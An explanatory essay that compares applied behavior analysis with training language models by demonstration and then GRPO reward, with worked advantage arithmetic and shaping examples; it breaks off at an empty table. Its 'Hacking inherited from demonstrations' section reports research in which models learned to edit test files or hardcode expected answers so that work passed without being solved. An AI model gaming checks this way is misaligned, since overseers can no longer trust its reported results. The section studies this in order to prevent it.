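# What applied behavior analysis can teach about training language models by demonstration and then reward

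## Two ways of training by reward, and how to compare them

Applied behavior analysis is the practice of changing everyday behavior by changing what comes before and after it, mainly by rewarding what the teacher wants to see more of. It is best known as a therapy for autistic children, who may learn to speak, dress or play with others this way. Trainers also use it on animals. *Using Principles from Applied Behaviour Analysis to Address an Undesired Behaviour* is about pet dogs that jump up at people.

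Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn partly from reward. Developers first train a model to reproduce answers that someone else has written. Then the model produces its own answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People who work on these models have borrowed much of the vocabulary of applied behavior analysis, which suggests that its remedies might work for language models too. Whether they do depends on how each kind of training operates.

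### From Skinner's laboratory to the therapy room

The field grew out of the work of B. F. Skinner (1904–1990), an American psychologist who earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1931 and soon founded the laboratory science behind it, as *What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner* recounts. As a student, he built a chamber in which an experimenter could watch an animal and control the consequences of its actions. A rat might get a treat whenever it pressed a lever after a light came on, and over time it would press the lever as soon as the light appeared. Harvard's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models* places this work among the precursors of the methods now used to train chatbots.

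Skinner's main conceptual step was to separate this kind of learning, which he called operant, from the kind Ivan Pavlov had studied. In Pavlov's experiments, a dog salivates at a signal because food follows it, whatever the dog does. In Skinner's, the food depends on the press. Skinner thought Pavlov's kind of learning explained only a small part of what people do. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, argue that he separated the two too sharply, but applied behavior analysis developed from the study of operant learning.

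Its central term is reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more likely. Leaf, Cihon and colleagues (2021), in *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, give the example of a favorite television show after homework, which counts as reinforcement if homework then becomes more common. A cracker given as a reward is not reinforcement if the child's behavior stays the same, and a teacher can only find out by counting how often the behavior occurs.

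Researchers increasingly applied operant methods to people in the 1950s and 1960s. According to *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions* (Schreibman, Dawson and colleagues, 2015), many people believed that autistic children could not respond to treatment at all until Charles Ferster and Marian DeMyer showed in the early 1960s that these children could learn new skills through operant methods. Leaf and colleagues describe another early case, in which a young autistic boy risked losing his sight and needed to wear glasses. His therapists used shaping (rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behavior they wanted) and extinction (ending the reward for a behavior that used to earn it). Six months later, his mother reported that he still wore the glasses and no longer had tantrums.

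A 1987 study by Ivar Lovaas, at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the therapy famous. He gave young autistic children an average of 40 hours a week of one-to-one teaching for two to three years, breaking each skill into small parts and drilling them one at a time. He reported that 47 percent reached normal intellectual and educational functioning, compared with 2 percent of a control group. By the later 1980s researchers had also recorded problems with such structured teaching. According to Schreibman and colleagues, some children did not use their new skills outside the lesson, and some came to depend too heavily on the teacher's help. That researchers recorded these failures is a large part of why the field is useful to people training language models.

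The use of applied behavior analysis with autistic people remains sharply disputed. *Questioning the growing use of an autism therapy that may be ineffective* (Feldscher, 2026) reports the view of Ari Ne'eman, a Harvard health-policy scholar, that the therapy's growth is often bad for children. *In Defense of Applied Behavior Analysis and Evidence-Based Practice* (Travers and Tincani, 2025) argues that the charges of coercion, trauma and abuse rest on myths. *Building on Common Ground* (D'Agostino, Bhana-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 33 autistic adults and 37 parents of young autistic children. The parents rated the therapy more favorably than the autistic adults, who worried more about harm.

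### What kind of evidence the field has

Behavior analysts mostly experiment on one learner at a time. In a single-case experiment, the researcher measures a behavior repeatedly, first without the treatment and then with it, and may remove and restore the treatment to see whether the behavior changes in response. According to *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement*, professional guidelines ask for the effect to appear at least three times when the researcher changes the conditions, to guard against coincidence. A child may improve because she is getting older or because something changed at home, but such events are unlikely to coincide with the researcher's changes three times.

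So the design is good at establishing cause for that child, but much weaker at predicting whether another child will respond the same way. Studies of this type average about four participants, and *Single-case design meta-analyses in education and psychology* cautions that the causal relation holds only for the participant. Researchers also tend to judge the graphs by eye, and *From Research to Practice* points out that this may miss weak effects.

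*Applied Behavior Analysis in Children and Youth with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Gitimoghaddam, Chichkine and colleagues, 2022) covers 770 study records, with a median of three participants each. More than half came from a single journal, and only 49 compared one group of children with another. Among the records that measured the therapy's impact, between 63 and 88 percent reported improvement, depending on the outcome. But only 31 percent checked whether the new behavior carried over to other settings or people, and none measured the children's quality of life.

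Some claims in the field rest instead on reviews of clinical records, in which researchers count how often past patients had some event, such as a surge in self-injury after a reward ended. A review can cover far more people than a single-case experiment. But clinicians usually chose each procedure to help the patient rather than to compare procedures, so the patients who received one procedure may differ from those who received another.

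Larger trials exist as well. *The Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration* (2025), the National Academies' review of the therapy for the US military's health plan, drew on 37 controlled trials of intensive programs, four of them randomized. It called the evidence strong, with the firmest results for IQ and everyday adaptive skills in children aged two to nine. An earlier meta-analysis by Reichow and colleagues, which Gitimoghaddam and colleagues summarize, included only five studies. It found weak evidence that adaptive behavior improved and no evidence that autism symptoms became milder.

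That argument is about whether a whole package of therapy improves a child's life. The findings that bear on language models are narrower, such as what a learner does when help or rewards stop. Animal laboratories have studied many of the same processes under tighter control. A reader who doubts the therapy can still take these findings seriously, but whatever one thinks of the therapy, it matters how many learners each finding is based on.

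### Imitation, then reward

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it to predict an enormous quantity of existing writing. The resulting model can continue text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from one such model, Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it named Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. A model built on the same base with further training gave a two-sentence answer and stopped.

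The first part of that further training is the imitation stage, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning. Somebody supplies a task prompt, the text the model receives as input, together with a good response. The software goes through the response token by token. At each position it checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the demonstration, and it nudges the weights to raise that probability. In symbols, for a task prompt $x$ and a demonstrated response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training reduces

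$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The lower the probability the model gave the demonstrated token, the stronger the push on that token's score. The push is about ten times as strong at a probability of 0.01 as at 0.9. The procedure doesn't depend on what the model would have written by itself. Because the model takes no action for a consequence to follow, no reinforcement has taken place by the behavioral definition.

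In the reward stage, which is reinforcement learning proper, the model makes its own attempts. The software samples a response, scores it, and updates the weights so that similar text becomes more or less likely. At first, the scores came mainly from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, developers now often check whether the final answer matches the key or the program passes its tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes this approach as the basis of most open reasoning models. Reinforcement here means an update that raises the probability of rewarded text.

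Whether a response should become more or less likely depends on how its score compares with how well the model usually does on that problem. A success is more informative on a problem the model nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from each score and use the difference, called the advantage. The response becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

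A widely used way to get the baseline is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *F-GRPO* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues in 2024. The model answers the same task prompt several times, and the group supplies its own standard of comparison. For $G$ responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is its score minus the group mean $m$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$:

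$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}.$$

Take eight responses to an algebra problem, two correct (score 1) and six wrong (score 0). The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from it average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The same arithmetic gives quite different numbers when the model is better or worse at the problem:

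| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly raises the probability of a rare success and strongly lowers that of a rare failure. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so one response can have a positive advantage only if others have negative ones. The six wrong answers in the example therefore become less likely, even though they scored zero and incurred no penalty.

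The top and bottom rows matter most. When all eight responses earn the same score, whether all right or all wrong, each score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that group. (In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Such groups are common. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will get all eight attempts wrong in about 66 percent of groups; at one time in a hundred, the figure is 92 percent. Most of the computing time on a hard problem can therefore go into attempts that teach the model nothing.

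The full GRPO objective, which *SVoT* (2026) sets out, multiplies the change in probability of every token in a response by the same advantage, $A_i$. It also caps how much a single round of updates can gain by changing a token's probability, and penalizes the model for moving far from a reference copy of itself. This penalty can shift the weights slightly even when every advantage is zero, but it carries no information about the task.

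The imitation and reward stages both adjust the log-probability of a piece of text according to a weight. In the imitation stage, another author wrote the text and the weight is always positive. In the reward stage, the model wrote the text and the weight is the text's advantage, which can be negative. The model can therefore learn what to avoid in the reward stage, as Lambert notes of training on human feedback, but only from text it has produced.

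### Where the learners differ

An animal's response to reward depends on its condition. Food is a strong reinforcer for a hungry pigeon and a weak one for a pigeon that has just eaten. A language model has no hunger, and its thousandth correct answer can earn exactly the same advantage as its first if the other rewards in the group are the same both times. Eating also takes time. A pigeon can't peck while it eats, so delivering food lowers its rate of pecking, and removing the food gives it more time to peck. Researchers who compare a pigeon's rate of pecking before and after a reward ends must allow for this. The same comparison in a model needs no such correction, because the model spends no time eating.

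A bigger difference is when learning happens. Consequences keep changing a child's behavior after the therapist leaves, but developers usually freeze a model's weights before they release it. A user's praise or irritation can influence the rest of that conversation, because it becomes part of the text the model reads, but it doesn't change the weights unless the company later collects the exchange and trains on it. A behavior that was rewarded in training therefore doesn't fade when it goes unrewarded in use.

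The whole-response update also has no close match in a well-run lesson. A good teacher gives a reward, such as a cracker, immediately, so that it follows the behavior she wants and little else. Under GRPO, a 2,000-token response gets one score at the end, and a crucial algebra step receives the same advantage as a stock phrase in the opening line. Some developers score individual steps instead, which is closer to what the teacher does, though each step may still contain many tokens.

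What counts as a reward also differs. A teacher has to find out whether a cracker reinforces a child's behavior. In a model, a positive advantage raises an answer's probability by design, because the update rule computes the weight changes that raise it. The model's reward is relative, too. A pigeon that pecks correctly eight times and eats each time has had eight reinforcers, but a model that answers correctly eight times has had none, as the table above shows.

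Researchers who study models have an advantage over behavior analysts because they can copy the learner. To find out what a child would have done without a treatment, a behavior analyst must withdraw it and watch, but by then the child has already changed. A machine-learning researcher can train two copies from identical weights, one with the suspected cause and one without it, and compare them. Evidence about causes can therefore be clearer for models than for children, although researchers often train only a few copies because each one is expensive.

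### When a likeness counts

Because the two ways of training differ so much, using the same word for a failure in each is weak evidence that the failures are alike. A failure in a language model is a real counterpart of one in an animal or a child if it has the same cause, the same observable sign, and the same remedy.

"Same cause" means the same arrangement of conditions: what earns the reward, what the reward depends on, and what else was present when it came. The machinery differs, since neurons and weight updates have little in common. Almost any two learning failures could match when described in terms this abstract, which is why the requirement about remedies is needed. If two failures really arise from the same arrangement, then changing it in the same way should relieve both, and an experimenter can test whether it does.

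Experiments with pigeons show how far the sign alone can mislead. For decades, the standard example of operant behavior was a pigeon pecking a lighted key for food. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins, whose work Lewon and Domjan review, lit a key shortly before delivering grain and gave the grain whether or not the bird pecked. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key anyway, most for the first time between the 20th and 40th trial. Williams and Williams then canceled the grain whenever the bird pecked. All ten pigeons trained under that rule from the start began pecking, and nine continued. Birds that had earlier earned food by pecking slowed only slightly under the new rule and went on for more than 1,000 trials.

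To an observer, these pecks look like ordinary rewarded pecks by the same species in the same apparatus, but they have a different cause and need a different remedy. If the birds had kept pecking because it produced food, they should have stopped when pecking cancelled the food, but they did not. The pairing of light and grain sustained the pecking, so the remedy would be to break that pairing.

Learning curves from the two fields can also look alike but have different causes. Suppose a child learning to name pictures stops improving halfway through the morning, and a model's success rate on a set of hard problems levels off. The child may have had enough of the crackers used as rewards, in which case a break or a better treat will help. The model may have stalled because all eight responses to each problem are wrong, so every advantage is zero. Multiplying every score by ten would leave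 those advantages at zero. It would not change the advantages even in a group with both right and wrong responses, because the mean and standard deviation would grow tenfold along with the scores. The model needs problems on which some of its attempts succeed.

A likeness between two failures is real if it meets all three requirements, partial if it meets only some, and verbal if the failures share nothing but a name. The requirements are not equally important to someone training a model. A matching sign shows the trainer what to look for, but the reason to read about children and pigeons is the hope of borrowing a remedy, and a remedy borrowed only because the signs match may do as little as the tenfold reward did.

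## Choosing demonstrations that reward can build on

Lumen Learning's *Reinforcement*, an introductory psychology text, explains that reinforcement works only if the learner already performs some version of the behavior. Suppose a trainer wants a man who never exercises to jog a quarter of a mile. If the trainer waits for the jog, there will be nothing to reward. But the man sometimes walks around his house, so the trainer can reward that first and ask for more later. The starting repertoire is what a learner does before teaching begins.

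Trainers therefore define the final behavior precisely enough for different observers to count the same thing, then record how often the learner does it or anything like it before choosing the first step. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* describes ten sessions of this recording with two sheep, Fauna and Forrest. The sheep often moved away from the trainer and rarely did anything the researchers later chose to reward, so the researchers began by asking only for movement toward the trainer. Fauna did this on 90 percent of trials, but Forrest neither faced nor approached the trainer on most trials in two of the next three sessions.

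Sequences of actions are harder still. A dog may roll, fetch and sit, but it almost never does all three in that order. If it chose at random among ten actions, it would do the right three in a row about once in a thousand tries. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* points out that such unguided exploration is inefficient whatever learning rule the animal follows, which is a good reason to expect the same problem in language models.

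When a learner never performs a behavior unprompted, a teacher can use a teaching prompt. She can perform the action for the learner to copy (modelling) or move the learner's hands through it (physical guidance), and then reward the result. The imitation stage of language model training resembles modelling, except that it needs no reward. The closest equivalent to physical guidance is a hint that puts part of the solution in the task prompt.

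### How often a group has something to teach

Under GRPO, a group of attempts teaches the model about the task only if the scores differ, because identical scores make every advantage zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $g$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^g$ and all succeed with probability $p^g$. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - (1-p)^g - p^g.$$

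For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Share of groups with mixed results |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 8.3% | 50% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |

Demonstrations that raise the success rate from 1 percent to 30 percent make useful groups twelve times as common, though the model still fails most attempts.

Larger groups are more likely to contain both successes and failures, but they take more computation. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate the success rate at which half of all groups are mixed in this way. It is 8.3 percent for groups of eight, 4.2 percent for groups of 16 and 2.1 percent for groups of 32, so doubling the computation roughly halves the success rate the model needs. At 1 percent, even groups of 64 are mixed only 47 percent of the time, and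 at zero no group of any size is mixed.

An average success rate can hide this problem. A model that has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem produces mixed groups 94 percent of the time. A model that always solves 30 percent of the problems and never solves the rest has the same average but produces no mixed groups. Putting an average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the share of mixed groups.

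Whether a model needs demonstrations depends on its starting repertoire. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), reward training without an imitation stage hardly converged, because the base model followed the task so poorly that nearly everything it wrote scored badly. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), by contrast, imitation did not help. The researchers fine-tuned a model on general conversation before reward training in mathematics. Ten imitation steps of 512 examples each left the final results close to those from reward training alone, and more than 20 steps made them substantially worse. A model that can already attempt the task may gain nothing from demonstrations, especially demonstrations of something else.

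### Demonstrating habits rather than answers

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why two models, each with about three billion weights, responded so differently to reward. The models were Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a set of numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of reward training, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

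The researchers suspected that Qwen already had useful habits that Llama lacked. They used another language model to count four of them in the written solutions:

- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working;
- subgoal setting, or splitting the problem into smaller steps;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Before any reward training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama did. During reward training, Qwen's scores rose as it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama did little of either throughout.

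To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on demonstrations before the reward stage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, wrote five sets of solutions. One set showed all four habits, one showed only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one other habit. There were also two control sets, one with no reasoning and one with meaningless filler as long as real reasoning. Both models improved substantially under reward after training on demonstrations with backtracking, and Llama caught up with Qwen. After training on either control set, Llama finished at about 30 to 35 percent, roughly the same as without demonstrations, so longer answers alone did not help.

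The researchers also made a version of the all-habits set in which every final answer was wrong, and Llama learned just as well from it. This makes sense because the reward stage could pick out correct solutions by checking the final answers, but it had little chance to strengthen backtracking in a model that almost never backtracked.

Whether a habit survived reward training depended partly on which other habits the demonstrations contained. When they contained all four, reward training strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the demonstrations paired them only with backtracking.

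These experiments covered two small models and one game. Wrong demonstrations may do unusually little harm in Countdown because a model can check any candidate answer with simple arithmetic. A model that copied wrong medical advice would have no such check. But the benefit didn't depend on demonstrations of Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama further on mathematical web pages that they had selected and adapted to show the same habits, and it again improved about as much as Qwen.

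Training a language model does resemble teaching an animal or a person here. In both cases, progress stalls because the learner rarely does what would earn the reward, and demonstrating the behavior and then rewarding it helps the learner improve again. The control sets are the most important evidence for this comparison because they show that the demonstrations worked by adding the missing behavior, not just by adding practice.

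### When imitation removes variety

Demonstrations can also make other behavior less likely. Showing a child a new way to ask for juice needn't weaken the ways she already has. But in a language model, the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so raising the probability of the demonstrated token leaves less for the others. After enough repetition, the model may write nearly the same thing every time, which makes its eight attempts little more useful than one.

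Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, describe an extreme case. They built simulated Brazilian companies, planted errors in the tax filings, and scored a model's audit by what its missed errors and false alarms would cost. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 80 successful audits. Before fine-tuning, it reported 56 errors across five test companies, but only two were real. Afterwards it reported none, and in one audit 58 of its 60 actions were the same request to list records.

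The reward stage then had no differences to learn from. The model audited each of four companies four times, and all four audits of each company cost the same. The original model's audits showed the same pattern, even with more randomness in its sampling, so imitation can't be the whole reason the reward stage failed to start.

Theodoro and Theodoro call their training results diagnostic only and list several faults. The most telling fault is that the fine-tuning software cut off the demonstrations before the expert reported errors and submitted the audit, so a model that never reports an error may be copying them faithfully. In a later training run with corrected software, scores differed within some groups, but the model still found no errors of its own in any of 30 test audits. Reward training needs varied scores, but they don't guarantee that it will teach the intended behavior.

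Aphale and Liu made a better-controlled comparison. They saved copies of a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, after one to almost six passes through the same demonstrations, gave each copy identical reward training, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Before reward training, the extra passes raised the success rate from 15.1 to 18.7 percent but nearly halved the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. During reward training, the share of test problems solved within ten attempts peaked at 80.6 percent for the one-pass copy and 48.1 percent for the copy with the most passes.

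In one run, that copy's success rate had fallen to 2 percent by step 200 of the reward stage. At that rate, the formula implies that about 85 percent of groups carry no information. This explains why the model would struggle to recover, but it explains the fall less well, because a group without advantages doesn't push the model toward right or wrong answers.

Another reason for caution is that a more thorough test, with 128 attempts per problem, found a much smaller gap after the reward stage. The one-pass copy solved 59.7 percent of problems within ten attempts, and the copy with the most passes solved 55.3 percent. All five copies also did worse in this test after reward training than before it, so the reward training may have suited this model badly. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, succeeded on 35 to 41 percent of attempts before the reward stage. Reward training improved all of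 its copies slightly, and extra passes did no clear harm.

Adding randomness didn't solve the problem. Aphale and Liu tried label smoothing, which trains a model to give every token a little probability. The smoothed model succeeded on 60 percent of attempts before the reward stage, a rate at which about 98 percent of groups should be mixed. It then did worse under reward than any other copy, peaking at 21.4 percent solved within ten attempts. So neither high entropy nor a promising success rate is enough by itself, and spreading probability across more tokens doesn't give a model several workable approaches.

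Other research suggests that a loss of variety is common but often reversible. In *E3-TIR* (2026), models that had learned to use tools by imitation started the reward stage strongly, then stagnated as their attempts became more alike. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) examined models that had lost variety because they were rewarded for signals computed from their own probabilities. After 40 steps of ordinary reward training, two low-variety copies came within half a percentage point of the accuracy reached by copies from earlier in training. The copy with the least variety briefly reached 13.9 percent but then fell to 12.9 percent, while its earlier counterpart reached 14.3 percent.

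### Whether scores after imitation predict the final result

Companies often give the imitation and reward stages to separate teams, and the imitation team hands over the model with the best test score. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by training hundreds of models on mathematics, using more than a million GPU hours. They compared two scores taken after imitation, the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64).

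The single-attempt score predicted the ranking after reward fairly well. Their rank correlation was between 0.69 and 0.78, where 1 would mean that the order never changed. Pass@64, which counts a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds, was a better predictor, with a correlation between 0.92 and 0.98. This makes sense because reward can turn an occasional success into a regular one.

The single-attempt score was most misleading when the demonstrations were repetitive or easy. In one comparison, eight passes through the same examples gave a better score than two passes but a worse model after training with reward. Training on only the shortest solutions raised scores quickly but left less room for later improvement. Some repetition was still useful, since two passes through half the examples worked better than one pass through all of them in most experiments.

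*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that gives some demonstrated tokens more weight than others. Models trained this way sometimes scored no better after imitation than models trained the ordinary way, but did better after identical reward training.

Even pass@64 can fail to show which models will do well under reward. In Aphale and Liu's experiments, it stayed between 90 and 93 percent for every copy of the Qwen model, although the copies fared very differently under reward. Pass@64 measures whether a model can solve a problem at least once in 64 attempts, but not how often a small group of attempts will include a solution. A model with a 5 percent success rate on a problem has about a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but only about a third of its groups of eight attempts will contain both successes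 and failures.

### Hacking inherited from demonstrations

Reward can build on bad habits as readily as good ones. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turned the Countdown puzzle into a programming task with two files, one for the solution and one for the test that checks it. The model could edit both, so it could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by changing the test so that any answer passed. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately, so they could count exactly how often a model passed the test without solving the puzzle.

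They collected about 16,000 demonstrations from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Following common practice, they kept only the demonstrations that passed the test. This filter could not remove cheating that passed the test, and 1.2 percent of the remaining 15,599 demonstrations contained it.

With reward training alone, two of eight models learned to hack. Khalifa and colleagues then gave the other six the demonstrations before reward training. After imitating them, the models still almost never hacked, but within 100 steps of reward training, hacking had begun to spread. Gupta and Joshi count two of the six as hackers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, whose hacking peaked at 80 to 90 percent of attempts. Two smaller models hacked less than 20 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

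Such growth is easy to understand under GRPO. If one attempt at a hard puzzle cheats successfully and the other seven fail, the cheat gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. In a controlled study that Gupta and Joshi review, the damage from an exploitable habit depended on how often it appeared at the start multiplied by how much more reward it earned than the alternatives.

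The proportion of bad demonstrations seems to matter more than their number. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used sets of 2,000 demonstrations in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80 percent with any of these sets, compared with less than 20 percent with the original set. The 5 percent set contained only 100 hacks, while the original contained about 190.

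The researchers also removed every hack from the original demonstrations and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again. Hacking stayed near zero throughout the reward stage, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests also reduced hacking, but the stricter version of that instruction cut honest success to zero.

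This is strong evidence that the demonstrations caused the hacking in that model, since the model and the reward were the same in both runs. It also extends the behavioral rule about starting repertoires to behavior that nobody meant to teach. The hacking can also spread beyond the setting where the model learned it. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3 percent before training to 38 percent after imitation and reward. The model cheated mainly by writing in the answers that the visible tests expected.

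### Checks before the reward stage

A trainer can find many of these problems with little compute by sampling the model on the problems it will practice, using the same group size and randomness as in the reward stage. The trainer needs the success rate for each problem, because an average can hide differences between problems. Aphale and Liu ran 16 attempts per problem and kept the problems with between one and 14 successes. But 16 failures don't prove that a problem is out of reach. A model with a 1 percent success rate will fail all 16 attempts about 85 percent of the time, and it takes about 300 attempts without a success to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 percent.

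The trainer can use the same samples to count the mixed groups, those with both right and wrong answers, without the formula. Reading some of the samples is also useful, because a mixed group can still consist of eight versions of one approach. If few groups are mixed, the trainer can demonstrate the missing habit, choose easier problems or use larger groups. If the attempts are nearly identical, an earlier checkpoint from the imitation stage may be a better starting point.

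To choose among several copies of a model, Kang and colleagues suggest first dropping any that have both a lower score and a higher prediction error on demonstrations not used in their training, then ranking the rest by pass@64. A short trial of the reward stage on the best two or three would guard against the cases that pass@64 misses.

Developers need to inspect the demonstrations themselves for unwanted habits, because a model that shows almost no hacking after imitation can still take it up under reward. The inspection has to use a stricter check than the reward does, or it will miss the cheating that the reward later strengthens. Reading a sample by hand is a weak safeguard because, if 1.2 percent of the demonstrations are hacks, a random sample of 100 has about a 30 percent chance of containing none. In Countdown-Code, a short program that compares the files before and after each demonstration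 would catch every hack.

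## Raising the requirement step by step

Shaping gradually builds a behavior that the learner has never shown and doesn't pick up by copying. The teacher defines the target, finds the nearest thing the learner already does, and rewards that. Once it happens reliably, she rewards only behavior that is a little closer to the target. If the learner stops responding, she goes back to the last step that worked.

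Suppose a boy says "buh" when he wants a ball, and his teacher wants him to say "ball, please." She hands him the ball for "buh" until he says it nearly every time. Then she stops giving him the ball for "buh" and waits. He says "buh" again, louder, then "buh-buh," then something like "baw," and she hands over the ball at once. From then on, she gives him the ball only for "baw." The procedure depends on the boy varying what he says when "buh" stops working, because if he only repeated it, she would have nothing new to reward.

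In *Shaping*, a guide for practitioners, Harrington recommends a first step just beyond the learner's current best. If the step is too large, the learner earns nothing and may give up. If it is too small, training takes so long that the learner tires of the treat before reaching the target. Harrington's rule of thumb is to raise the requirement after two steady sessions rather than one good one.

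Rushing can also bring back the behavior a new skill was meant to replace. Therapists often teach children to ask for things they used to get by hitting or screaming. A short, easy request works best at first, but therapists later want a fuller one, and trying to teach it often brings back the hitting or screaming. Ghaemmaghami, Hanley and colleagues (2018), in *Shaping complex functional communication responses*, avoided this with four children by shaping the fuller request out of the simple one. They raised the requirement in steps and checked whether the child's requests changed with each step. With two of the children, they also showed that the shaping was necessary.

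### A requirement that follows the learner

Two teachers shaping the same child's behavior may raise the requirement at different times. In *Percentile Reinforcement* (1973), Platt made this decision a calculation so that laboratories could study shaping under controlled conditions. In *Shaping in the 21st century* (1994), Galbicka proposed using the same calculation in applied settings, which would make training consistent across trainers while still adapting it to each learner.

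Under a percentile schedule, the teacher ranks the learner's last $m$ responses from lowest to highest and rewards the next response if it beats the one ranked $k$. If she wants to reward a share $w$ of responses, she sets

$$k = (m+1)(1-w).$$

The formula comes from counting gaps. The last $m$ responses divide the scale into $m+1$ gaps, including the one below the lowest response and the one above the highest. If the learner is neither improving nor declining, and each response is independent of the others, the next response is equally likely to fall into any gap. There are $k$ gaps below the $k$-th lowest response, so the chance of beating it is $1 - k/(m+1)$. Setting this equal to $w$ and solving for $k$ gives the formula.

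Say a teacher wants a boy to make longer eye contact, and his last nine gazes lasted 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12 seconds. To reward half of his gazes, she sets $w = 0.5$, which gives $k = 10 \times 0.5 = 5$. The fifth-shortest gaze lasted five seconds, so the next one must last longer than that to earn a reward. To reward only a fifth of them, she sets $w = 0.2$, which gives $k = 8$. The eighth-shortest gaze lasted nine seconds, so the next one must last longer than nine.

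After every response, the newest value replaces the oldest. The requirement rises as the boy improves and falls if he tires, so the teacher doesn't have to decide when to lower it. With a fixed requirement that she raises occasionally, the share of rewarded responses climbs until nearly all qualify, then drops sharply at the next increase. A percentile schedule keeps the share near $w$, or somewhat above it while the learner is improving.

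*Improving social gaze behavior in fragile X syndrome* (Gannon, Britton et al., 2018) used this schedule with 20 boys who had fragile X, an inherited intellectual disability that often makes eye contact difficult. A gaze qualified if it lasted longer than about half of the boy's previous ten. Software tracked this and picked half of the qualifying gazes at random to earn a token. The boys could exchange about ten tokens for a five-minute break with a favorite item. Over two days, the researchers scheduled 320 trials for ten of the boys and 160 for the other ten. Gazes became significantly longer in six of the boys scheduled for 320 trials and three of those scheduled for 160.

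Since all 20 boys had the same schedule, the experiment supports more practice but can't show that the formula works better than a teacher's judgment. The therapists also gave reminders, gestures and relaxation exercises. Gannon and colleagues had the impression that the boys who made the most eye contact at the start tired quickly, and that some gave up. A percentile schedule may contribute to this, because even a boy who already does well has to keep improving. The formula contains no target, so the teacher still has to decide when the behavior is good enough.

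She must also choose $m$, the number of recent responses used to set the requirement. Athens, Vollmer and St. Peter Pipkin tried the method with four students who needed to stay on task longer in *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, and it worked best when $m$ was 20. A larger $m$ keeps one unusual response from moving the requirement much, but also makes the requirement adjust more slowly when the student's behavior really changes.

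### How GRPO compares

GRPO also judges a learner against its own performance. *CoRPO* (2025) describes the method as measuring a response against sampled peers rather than against absolute correctness. The details differ from a percentile schedule in several places:

| | Percentile schedule | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
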